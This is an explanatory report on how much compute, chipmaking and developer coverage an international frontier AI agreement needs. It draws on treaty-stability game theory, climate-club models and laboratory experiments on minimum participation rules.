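# Participation and compute-coverage thresholds for a frontier AI coalition

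## What it means for an AI agreement to cover enough

A frontier AI coalition is a group of states that agree to limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. The agreement binds only its members, but any state with the chips, money and engineers could build the kind of system they worry about. How well the agreement works therefore depends on its coverage, meaning the share of a given capacity that falls under the agreement and that members can check. The capacity can be AI computing power, chipmaking, or the companies and institutes that train leading models. A coalition may hold nearly all of one and much less of another, so a figure such as 90 per cent coverage means little unless the capacity is specified.

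### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The models that meet such definitions change as the field advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, not by a fixed amount of computing power.

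Lawmakers, by contrast, need a rule that developers can apply before training begins, when there is no model to test. California's 2025 law on frontier AI therefore sets its threshold by training compute. As the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

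In a training run, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it captures the patterns in a large body of data. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses. AI chips do enormous numbers of these operations at the same time, and their speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do at most about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. If developers get 40 per cent of that in practice, because chips wait for data and for each other, a single H100 would need almost 8,000 years to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. About 32,000 of them would need three months.

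Frontier training requires hardware and power on an industrial scale. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, each drawing around 1,000 watts at full load. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts.

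Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. For example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts them as 2 million H100-equivalents. The world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

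AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, but data and algorithms are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern because governments can detect it, restrict access to it and measure it, and because few firms make the hardware. They also concede that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with far less computing power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a count of FLOP as a first filter for risk in most treaty proposals.

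### Taking effect and working

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty takes effect in the manner and on the date set out in its text. The entry-into-force threshold is the number, share or list of states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Negotiators choose this threshold, and lawyers can identify the exact day states meet it.

The effectiveness threshold is the coverage at which an agreement achieves its purpose, whatever its legal status. No one can choose this threshold, because it depends on what the members have promised and what outsiders can do with their capacity.

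Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP and becomes binding once fifty states with 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power have ratified it. Sixty states with 95 per cent ratify, so the treaty clears its entry-into-force threshold. But if the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, one million of them, the residual compute, are still outside the treaty. On the same assumptions as before, a non-member that owns 200,000 of these could complete a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, six times the cap. If the treaty was meant to prevent anyone from training such a model, 95 per cent was too little.

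The coverage percentage becomes even more misleading as the world's computing stock grows. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the world's stock in the invented case doubles and every state's share stays the same, coverage is still 95 per cent, but the outsider now has 400,000 H100-equivalents.

Conversely, a few states that control an irreplaceable stage of chip production might hold outsiders back through export licences alone, with no treaty in force.

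An ineffective treaty can also lose its legal force. Under narrow conditions, the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks one likely trigger would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

### Computing power, chipmaking and developers

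Computing power is harder to count than it seems because it can be assigned to a country by location, owner or user. For example, an American cloud company could own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer. A coalition that included the United States but not Malaysia or China could count that data centre only if it assigned computing power by owner.

Compute can be counted by location or by the nationality of its operator, because international law recognises a state's jurisdiction both over its territory and over its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing power. The 48 per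 cent figure is rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total and public reporting on China was thin. Even so, it suggests that counting by location alone understates American reach by a lot. Jurisdiction over a company still falls short of control, since the host state also has a legal claim and the company may resist both governments.

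Whether computing power is counted by location or by owner also affects national totals. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Some of that gap may come from the different periods and from smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out.

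Users of AI chips are harder to identify than owners or hosts. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI notes in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), and a customer can rent chips from another continent. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that an AI chip, unlike a missile, can be used remotely. For an agreement on training, users matter most because they decide what to train, but inspectors need the cooperation of owners and hosts to identify them.

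Coverage also depends on finding undeclared chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Even the low figure is about nine times what the three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would need. If China joined an agreement, those chips would be on member territory, but they would add nothing to coverage until inspectors could find them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses ways to verify a chip's location.

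The answer is different for chipmaking because it is a chain of stages, from design through fabrication and memory to the machines that equip the factories. Averaging a coalition's shares of these stages is not useful, because an outsider that wants to make its own advanced chips needs every stage, and the coalition can stop it by withholding one that the outsider cannot replace. Such a stage, controlled by one or a few firms or states, is called a chokepoint. The Netherlands has a small share of the world's AI chips, but the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. That could make the Netherlands a pivotal state, meaning one without which a threshold cannot be met.

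Control of a stage in the AI supply chain is no easier to assign than ownership of a data centre. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the chain and Swiss territory to only one. They link Vietnam-based companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. They caution that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

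Controlling chipmaking also takes effect slowly, because it restricts the supply of new chips but not the use of those already installed. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A coalition that cut off all supply today could therefore still face capable outsiders for years, and some of them might build a rival chip supply chain in the meantime.

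Finally, there are few frontier developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the United States and China as, in practice, the only states that produce frontier models. If coverage is measured by frontier developers, those two governments might be nearly enough. But the count depends on how "frontier" is defined. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a definition that includes developers up to a year behind the leader would count the leading Chinese developers, while a six-month cutoff would exclude them and make a coalition without China appear to cover everyone.

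Developers can also move, and more easily than data centres, which take months to build and stay where they are. Developers who relocate would still need chips. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, warns that so few people can advance the frontier that a non-member would gain disproportionate capability if a handful of them moved there.

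### How the obligation sets the bar

How much coverage is enough depends above all on what the members promise to do. If member states promise to test their developers' models for dangerous abilities and share the results, each new member adds information, and a state that refuses to join takes nothing away from what the members have learned. Such an agreement is useful even at low coverage and becomes more useful as coverage grows, so it has no sharp effectiveness threshold.

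A cap on training is far easier for an outsider to defeat. Its members give up something valuable to prevent a certain kind of system from being built, but one capable outsider could still build it. The MIRI team accepts that a single reckless project outside the agreement could nullify the caution of everyone inside. The cap's success depends on whether any one outsider can assemble enough compute for the forbidden run, which the percentage of compute inside the agreement indicates only indirectly. A million H100-equivalents scattered among fifty poorly connected owners are less of a threat than 200,000 held by one determined state.

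How much compute an agreement must cover also depends on the level of its cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times smaller than one of 10^26, so about 320 H100s could finish it in three months. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with caps and oversight thresholds as low as 10^21 FLOP. If danger begins at that level, almost any computing capacity outside the agreement is enough to defeat it.

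The MIRI team nonetheless argues that partial adoption can work. In its plan, a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud access would deny them to outsiders and watch for large training runs. It would respond to a prohibited project first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling hardware. The argument has some force, because the effectiveness threshold falls when members are willing to act against non-members. But the plan replaces missing coverage with coercion, and it assumes that the coalition includes the states best able to resist. The team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts from American and Chinese participation. Better algorithms are a further difficulty, since they reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. The team expects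 that a state short of chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage through better algorithms. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want FLOP thresholds reviewed every couple of months, which suggests they are less confident that any fixed number will remain adequate.

Finke considers a middle case, in which the members of NATO and China sign a training cap and some states with much smaller but real capability stay out. The concern is how quickly one of those states could build up if it suddenly acquired the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which is short enough for members to stay ahead. On this view, a cap may be worth signing without full coverage, provided its members can detect an outsider's buildup and withdraw in time.

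### Core allies, partner hosts and the rest

The states most likely to form the core of a Western-led coalition are the United States, its treaty allies (the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand) and Taiwan, together called the core allies. Taiwan is listed separately because its defence treaty with the United States lapsed in 1980 and most governments do not recognise it as a state. A Taiwanese company makes nearly all leading AI chips, so an agreement may be unable to contain much without Taiwan, yet a treaty open only to recognised states could not count its ratification.

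Partner hosts are states such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which house many US-designed chips without being treaty allies of the United States. Their data centres fall outside the core allies if compute is counted by location, but many of the same machines may be American if it is counted by owner. Checking also matters most in these states. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with large-scale smuggling.

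China belongs to neither group, and its absence matters most. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also outside, as are India, Israel, Switzerland and other states that are on good terms with Washington but have no defence treaty with it. Brazil shares a collective defence pact with the United States, the Rio Treaty of 1947, but is outside because the core allies include no Latin American states. These groups can change. India, for example, would become a partner host once it housed enough American-designed chips.

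### What kinds of evidence exist

No binding international cap on AI training exists, so the evidence on how much coverage one would need to succeed is indirect. Economic models use assumed costs and benefits to work out when a state does better by joining a treaty than by staying out, and how a participation rule changes that choice. Experiments test whether people behave as the models predict by giving volunteers a simplified version of the same choice with real money at stake, though a volunteer with a few dollars to lose is a weak proxy for a government.

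Past treaties show which entry-into-force rules states have accepted and how long ratification took, but the cases are few, and ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear tests resemble AI only in part. Counts of chips and factories can establish how much of each the core allies cover today, though with wide margins of error for undeclared hardware. Calculations of what outsiders could train with the compute left outside the agreement bear most directly on the effectiveness threshold, but they go out of date fastest because algorithms keep improving. The texts of proposed and signed AI agreements show which states their drafters thought indispensable, but judging whether the drafters were right requires the counts and calculations.

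## Why states stay out, and what a minimum participation rule changes

A state outside a training cap would still benefit if the cap prevented a disaster, and it wouldn't have to limit its own training. Economists have studied this kind of free riding for over thirty years, mostly in pollution treaties, because a cleaner atmosphere benefits members and non-members. Their models assume that governments consider only their own country's gain. That assumption is crude, but it yields exact answers about how many states will join voluntarily and how a minimum participation rule changes that number.

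### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

There is no world government to force a state to sign a treaty or stay in one, so the economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements would hold together without an outside enforcer. In one of his two models, each state decides how much pollution to cut. It pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit of everyone's. The signatories choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while every other state chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

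Barrett then looks for a number of signatories at which no state wants to change sides. This test comes from earlier work on price-fixing cartels, and it requires a coalition to be both internally and externally stable. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) defines an agreement as internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining.

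In Barrett's other model, the same states interact repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat by withdrawing their own efforts. But the punishment also hurts the states that impose it, and they may prefer to forgive the cheat, so Barrett counts only punishments that states would not want to renegotiate away. In both models, an agreement does little better than no agreement when many states share a resource.

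### Ten equal states

In a simple example, ten identical states each decide whether to contribute to a common good. Contributing lowers a state's own payoff by 3.5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. A state that contributes alone loses 2.5, so without an agreement nobody contributes and every state gets zero. If all ten contributed, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

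If some of them form a coalition, it does whatever is best for its members jointly. With three members, each contribution costs 3.5 and returns only 3 to the coalition, so no member contributes. With four members, each contribution returns 4, so all four contribute. Each member then nets 0.5, while the six outsiders each get 4 without contributing.

This coalition of four is stable. If a member left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver would get zero instead of 0.5. If an outsider joined, it would get 1.5 instead of 4. Larger coalitions are unstable because at least four members would keep contributing after one left. The leaver would lose the benefit of 1 from its own contribution but save the cost of 3.5, a net gain of 2.5.

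| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get | Total for all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 | 65 |

In the ten-state example, the stable coalition has four members and achieves 40 per cent of the possible gain. Its size depends only on the ratio of a contribution's cost to its benefit for a single state, here 3.5, rounded up to the next whole number. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a game with a ratio of 2.5, which gives a stable coalition of three however many players there are. If the example had a hundred states, the stable coalition would still have four members and would achieve only 4 per cent of the possible gain.

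A higher cost makes the stable coalition larger but less valuable. If each contribution cost 9.5, all ten states would join without any special rule, and each would gain 0.5. The number of states that can sustain full cooperation varies greatly with the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) showed with a similar linear game that this number is fewer than three for some problems and at least 200 for others.

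Real states can also choose how much to contribute. Suppose a contribution of size q costs the contributor q²/2 and still gives every state a benefit of q. A state acting alone would contribute 1. Each member of a coalition of m states would contribute m, because the members maximize their combined payoff. With ten states, a member of a four-state coalition gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving, so it leaves. In a three-state coalition, a member gets the same payoff whether it stays or leaves. That coalition raises total contributions from 10 to 16, while full cooperation would raise them to 100.

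*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the mechanism behind such results as a carrot and a stick: the coalition does more when a state joins and less when one leaves. The penalty for leaving is too small to hold a large coalition together. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, also finds that at most three countries join in the standard model, and Grabisch and colleagues cite a version that allows four.

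A limit of three or four members may matter less for AI than for the climate. If the United States and China are the only states that produce frontier models, a coalition of two could include every state that has to give something up. The limit becomes a constraint when the agreement also needs the states that host data centres or make chips. On the other hand, staying out of a training cap is more tempting than staying out of the climate treaty in Barrett's model, because a state outside the cap could overtake the members as well as save the cost of complying.

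### What the rule changes

Suppose the ten states write into their treaty that it binds nobody until all ten have ratified it. A state that stays out now gets zero, because its absence cancels the agreement, instead of the 9 it would get if the others contributed without it. By joining, it would get 6.5. The coalition of ten is therefore internally stable, and it is also externally stable because no states are left outside. The rule leaves the burden and benefits of a contribution unchanged and changes only what a state expects to happen if it refuses.

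The same logic applies to lower thresholds. If the treaty requires seven members and exactly seven have joined, any member that left would void the treaty and lose its net payoff of 3.5. An eighth state would not join, because it gets 7 outside and would get 4.5 inside. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) also finds that the threshold determines the size of the coalition, using payoffs like those in Barrett's 1994 paper. Its model has the same rule that a treaty short of its ratification threshold is void even for the states that ratified it.

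A minimum participation rule also makes it safer to ratify first, because a state isn't bound until enough others have ratified. This could matter a great deal for a cap on AI training, since a government that stopped its own developers while waiting for its rivals to join might lose its lead.

### Would the others really cancel?

The main objection is that nine states would not abandon a good agreement just because the tenth refused to join. They would each gain 5.5 by going ahead without it and nothing by cancelling. They could sign a new treaty that required only nine members. If the tenth state foresees this, it expects to get 9 by refusing and 6.5 by joining, so it refuses.

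Every other state can reason the same way. The threat to cancel becomes fully believable only in a coalition of four, the size that formed without any rule, because if one member left, the remaining three would lose by carrying on.

A state that holds out can also demand payment for joining. The tenth state would lose 2.5 by joining, but its contribution is worth 1 to each of the other nine, so it could demand anything between 2.5 and 9. If the nine believed they would lose the whole agreement without it, they would together be willing to pay up to 58.5. A strict rule therefore holds the coalition together only if states believe it will be enforced, and the more firmly they believe this, the more the last state can demand.

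Economists disagree about what a state should expect when it leaves an agreement. According to Grabisch and colleagues, those who assume that any exit destroys the agreement find that all states can cooperate, while those who assume that the remaining members adjust and carry on find that only a few can. In *Climate Clubs*, a study of climate agreements backed by trade penalties, Nordhaus (2015) compares threats to dissolve a whole agreement to a doomsday device and thinks they can hold only a few countries together.

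In a middle view, a state considers who else would leave after it. In the ten-state example, this makes a coalition of eight stable as well as one of four. Each member of the eight gets 4.5. If one left, the remaining seven would get only 3.5 each, and more would leave to do better, until four members remained and every outsider got 4. The first state to leave would therefore end up with 4 instead of 4.5, so it does better to stay. Even without a believable threat to cancel everything, fear of a partial collapse can hold a fairly large group together, though not all ten.

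Harstad describes a milder threat, which members might actually carry out. They can respond to free riders by agreeing on a short treaty instead of a long one, in the hope of attracting more members next time. In his model, short treaties discourage investment in clean technology, because states expect those that have already invested to have to accept tighter limits in the next negotiation. The prospect of a short treaty therefore makes free riding less attractive, so a larger coalition can form.

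### Why states still agree to such rules

In the model in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003), even states that do not intend to sign a treaty agree to a minimum participation rule, although the rule is designed to stop free riding. The states first choose the minimum number of members, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they all set their policies. The rule sustains a coalition that includes only some of the states but is larger than a trivial one.

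In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 4 with no rule, when four states contribute, and 9 under a rule requiring nine contributors. A state that is confident of staying outside would vote for nine and against ten, since under a ten-state rule it would have to contribute and would get only 6.5. This is one reason states may choose a threshold below full participation.

The states that end up as members may also be content. If the rule requires eight members, each member gets 4.5 and each outsider gets 8, both more than any state could get without a rule. All ten states can therefore vote for a threshold of eight before they know which of them will have to contribute. With a threshold of seven, a state that would have been an outsider without the rule might become a member and get 3.5, slightly less than it would have had as an outsider.

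Unintended failures to ratify are another reason to set a lower threshold. Suppose all ten governments want to ratify, but each has a 5 per cent chance of failing because its parliament votes no or its coalition collapses. If these failures are independent, a treaty that requires all ten states takes effect about 60 per cent of the time, and one that requires nine takes effect about 91 per cent of the time. A threshold of nine also removes each state's veto, but the drawback is that one state can then stay out while the others go ahead. Tests with human players are the best available evidence on whether groups find this trade-off worthwhile.

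### Unequal states and side payments

A few states hold nearly all of the world's AI capacity. Such inequality can produce larger coalitions, though they are not always more effective. Grabisch and colleagues cite research in which large groups form only by including countries that contribute little, so emissions barely fall as membership grows. An AI treaty could have the same problem if fifty states with hardly any chips ratified it. The number of member states would then be a poor measure of how much compute the treaty covers.

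Payments between members can help when each faces different costs and benefits. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations Applied to Debris Mitigation* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) simulated an agreement among twelve spacefaring nations to bring satellites down at the end of their working lives. Members could pay one another so that each did at least as well as it would by leaving. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable. The best of these consisted of the three nations with the most launches and the three with the fewest.

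Those six accounted for about 65 per cent of launches, but total removals, including those by outsiders, reached only 46 per cent of what all twelve nations would have achieved together. Singer and Musacchio present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose some of its inputs for convenience, but it illustrates how a coalition with 65 per cent coverage can deliver less than 65 per cent of the benefit.

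Among identical states, payments do not solve the problem. In the ten-state example, a coalition of five has 7.5 to share among its members. Each member could get 4 by leaving, so keeping all five would take 20. If all ten states join, they have 65 to share but would need 90 to keep everyone in, so neither coalition can hold all its members, however it divides the gains.

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, also argues that when real treaties have to enforce themselves, payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation they can sustain. In his account of the ozone treaty, payments to poor countries helped, but the difficulty then became getting rich countries to pay.

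Nordhaus adds that payments can give members something new to fight over. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and the bargaining can go on without end.

### Penalties that grow with membership

Members can also penalize states that stay outside the agreement. In the ten-state example, a state is 2.5 better off outside the coalition than inside it when at least four others are members, so any penalty above 2.5 removes the reason to stay out. Grabisch and colleagues find that a fee for leaving can make larger coalitions stable, but it is weaker because a state that never joined would not have to pay it.

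Nordhaus tested penalties on non-members in a fifteen-region model of the world economy. Members of his climate club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined at any of the four carbon prices when the tariff was zero.

In his worked example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club made up of all the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25 per ton. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining, mainly because members collect the tariffs and outsiders pay them.

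The penalties stop working when the obligation becomes too costly. With a target carbon price of $50 a ton, a 5 per cent tariff almost achieved the target worldwide. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff and the few remaining members could not impose much of a penalty. The makers of an AI treaty would face a similar choice between stricter obligations and wider participation, since a strict cap on training would burden a state much more than a duty to share test results.

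Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think this promise lacks credibility and work out what happens if outsiders hit back. Joining then pays only if the number of other members exceeds a tipping point:

k̂ = (N − 1)/2 + g/(2t)

Here N is the number of states, g is what a state saves by not contributing, and t is what free trade with one partner is worth compared with a trade war. In the ten-state example, g is 2.5. If t is 1, the tipping point is 5.75, so a state gains by joining once six others have joined. If t is below about 0.28, a state never gains by joining.

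The first term of the formula puts the tipping point above half of the other states, so a government that doesn't know what the others will do is safer staying out, even if it would be better off if every state joined. Barrett and Dannenberg propose solving this with a minimum participation rule set at the tipping point. In the example, the treaty would not bind any state until six had signed, and the other four would then join out of self-interest.

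This use of the rule is more robust than requiring all ten states to join. It doesn't require anyone to believe that nine states would give up a good agreement because the tenth stayed out, and a threshold of six can still lead to full membership. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the trade measures of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, this way.

If states are unequal, getting one of them to join may be enough to bring in the rest. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, give an example with ten players, numbered 1 to 10. A player that joins gets 1 for each other player that joins, and a player that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number. At first nobody has joined. If player 10 joins, player 1 gets 1 by joining and 0.91 by staying out, so it joins. Player 2 then compares 2 with 1.82 and joins too, and so on up to player 9. If player 10 then leaves, all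 the others leave too.

If all the others have joined, player 10 gets 9 by joining and 9.1 by staying out, so the others would have to pay it a little to join and stay. Player 10 is the state that can tip the others into joining, and it is also in the best position to bargain.

The obvious penalty in an AI agreement is to deny outsiders advanced chips and cloud computing, as the MIRI team proposes. This would hurt outsiders more as more suppliers joined. Its effect would depend largely on whether one supplier's joining could lead the others to join, and on how much an outsider with its own chip industry would lose.

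### Goods that add up and goods that break at the weakest link

In the ten-state example the contributions add up, so nine are nearly as good as ten. Cuts in greenhouse gases work roughly like this. Other goods depend on the weakest link. A dyke, for example, protects nobody if one village leaves a gap. Suppose each state receives 10 if all ten contribute and nothing if any state fails to. Full cooperation is still worth 6.5 to each, but no state can free ride, because one that stops contributing loses its own benefit along with everyone else's.

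The remaining problem is trust. A state that contributes loses 3.5 if any of the other nine does not. If it thinks that each of them will contribute with the same independent probability, contributing is worth the risk only when that probability is above 89 per cent.

A minimum participation rule works well for goods that depend on the weakest link. It protects early ratifiers from loss if others stay out, and the threat to cancel is believable because the others gain nothing by going ahead without the last state. The objection to requiring every state to join is therefore weak for these goods, though it remains strong for goods where contributions add up. The danger with weakest-link goods is that a state that does not care about the good can stop everyone else by doing nothing.

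If a disaster strikes only beyond some known limit, a large state that expects enough others to act has good reason to act as well, because its own effort may be what prevents the disaster. But according to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, this reasoning fails when nobody knows where the limit is, and states go back to free riding.

AI agreements include goods of both kinds. Each state's safety research adds to a shared total, while a cap on training is closer to a weakest-link good. Only states with enough chips to exceed the cap can undermine it, so its participation rule should name those states or measure their capacity rather than count signatures.

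The weakest-link picture also assumes that a state that breaks the cap suffers along with everyone else. Some governments may believe they would win the race and control the result. Such a government has more reason to stay out than an ordinary free rider, and the threat to cancel the agreement would not deter it.

### A coverage threshold for AI developers

In August 2026, a writer with no formal training in computer science or game theory posted online a simple model that applies some of these ideas to AI. It describes when a company, rather than a state, would join an international regime and follow its rules. The variable c is the share of frontier AI capacity that the regime covers, from 0 to 1. The inputs are illustrative, not measured.

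Membership is worth V0 at zero coverage and gains ΔV as coverage rises to 1, so its value at coverage c is V0 + ΔV·c. Following the rules costs C. There is also a small probability, p_honest, that inspectors wrongly punish an honest member, which costs it F. The model sets the value of staying outside at zero, so joining pays when

V0 + ΔV·c − C − p_honest·F > 0

Solving for coverage gives the level at which a developer is indifferent between joining and staying out:

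c* = (C + p_honest·F − V0)/ΔV

The example sets V0 at 0, ΔV at 0.80, C at 0.20, p_honest at 0.06 and F at 1.46. The numerator is then 0.2876, and dividing it by 0.80 gives c* = 0.36. Developers would join once the regime covered more than 36 per cent of capacity.

Developers would also have to prefer honesty to secret cheating. In the example, cheating brings an extra gain of 0.35, less 0.10 for hiding it, and inspectors catch half of all cheats. The penalty F must then be at least 1.02 to deter cheating. At 60 per cent coverage, it must also stay below 4.67, or the risk of a wrongful penalty would keep honest developers away. If inspectors caught only a quarter of cheats, the chosen penalty of 1.46 would no longer deter cheating. Improving detection is safer than raising the penalty, because higher penalties also make membership less attractive.

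The c* of 0.36 is very sensitive to the assumed benefits of membership. If ΔV is half as large, c* doubles to 0.72. The model also leaves out free riding, because it sets the value of staying outside at zero however many others join. If an outsider's benefits also grew with coverage, at a rate of 0.50 against the members' 0.80, c* would be 0.96. If the outsider's rate were above about 0.51, no level of coverage would persuade a developer to join.

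Even with better inputs, c* would be a tipping point for joining, not an effectiveness threshold.

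## Laboratory experiments on participation rules and uncertain thresholds

In the stability model, willing states have little reason to cancel a profitable treaty just because others refuse to join. Experiments with real money test whether people behave this way.

### Voting on the threshold before joining

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), 72 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. Each player started each round with 10 points. The group first voted on how many members an agreement needed to take effect, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. Players then decided one by one whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. If enough joined, each member paid 10 points, and everyone in the group, member or not, received 4.5 points for each member who paid. If too few joined,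 nobody paid and everyone kept their 10 points.

In half of the games, every contribution produced a benefit, so the best outcome was for all six players to join and finish with 27 points each. Groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players then joined in 82 of those. Agreements of some size formed in 85 per cent of rounds. Players earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum. They would have earned 37 per cent by doing nothing, so they achieved about 80 per cent of the possible gain.

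In the other half, only the first three payments produced a benefit. The group did best if three players paid, earning 13.5 points each, and three rode free, earning 23.5. If all six paid, everyone got 13.5. Groups still chose a threshold of six in about a quarter of rounds. They chose three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the agreement then formed only 28 times. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked it had voted for a threshold of three. Overall, agreements formed in 47.5 per cent of these rounds, and players achieved about a third of the possible gain.

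A player who blocked a three-member agreement gave up 3.5 points to stop others from getting 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to an aversion to inequality, and suggest it may be why many environmental treaties require full or nearly full participation even where less would be enough.

The experiment also tested mild inequality. In half of the games, three players received 5 points per payment and the other three 4. When all six were needed for the best outcome, agreements formed in 82 per cent of rounds with unequal players and 88 per cent with equal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only three groups played each version, and the unequal players still faced the same cost and had one vote each.

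No group played without a participation rule, so it is uncertain how much the rule itself contributed. McEvoy and colleagues compare their 87.5 per cent with 22 to 60.5 per cent in three earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no participation rule, though those experiments also differed in other ways. More importantly, the software cancelled any agreement that fell short of its threshold, so five willing players could not decide to go ahead without the sixth. The experiment therefore does not test the objection that real states would go ahead anyway.

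### When members can go ahead without the holdouts

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players form an institution that would punish members who failed to contribute. Players first decided whether to join, and those who joined then decided whether to set it up. Everyone else could still free-ride on the members' contributions. Groups often created such institutions, which raised cooperation and earnings, but players were unwilling to create one that let others free-ride.

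In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld largely replicated this result with groups of four, then tried groups of eight and twelve. Their 308 students played for 20 rounds. Each student had 10 points per round, and the group shared 2.4 points for every point contributed. An institution committed its members to contributing all 10 points and cost each of them one more point. Any student who had offered to join could block it.

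| Players in the group | Rounds in which an institution formed | Attempts in which everyone offered to join | Near-complete coalitions that members approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 37% | 44% |
| 8 | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| 12 | 11% | 2% | 13% |

A near-complete coalition here is one with at least three-quarters of the group but not all of it. Members stood to gain a lot from such a coalition. If eleven of twelve players joined, each member would finish with 21 points instead of 10, while the free rider would get 32. Most members voted to go ahead, but about one in five always voted against near-complete coalitions, whatever the group size. These members almost always voted yes when everyone had joined.

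Larger groups failed mainly because they were more likely to include a player who refused on principle. If one player in five refuses on principle, a coalition of three has about an even chance of containing none, and a coalition of eleven has less than a one-in-ten chance.

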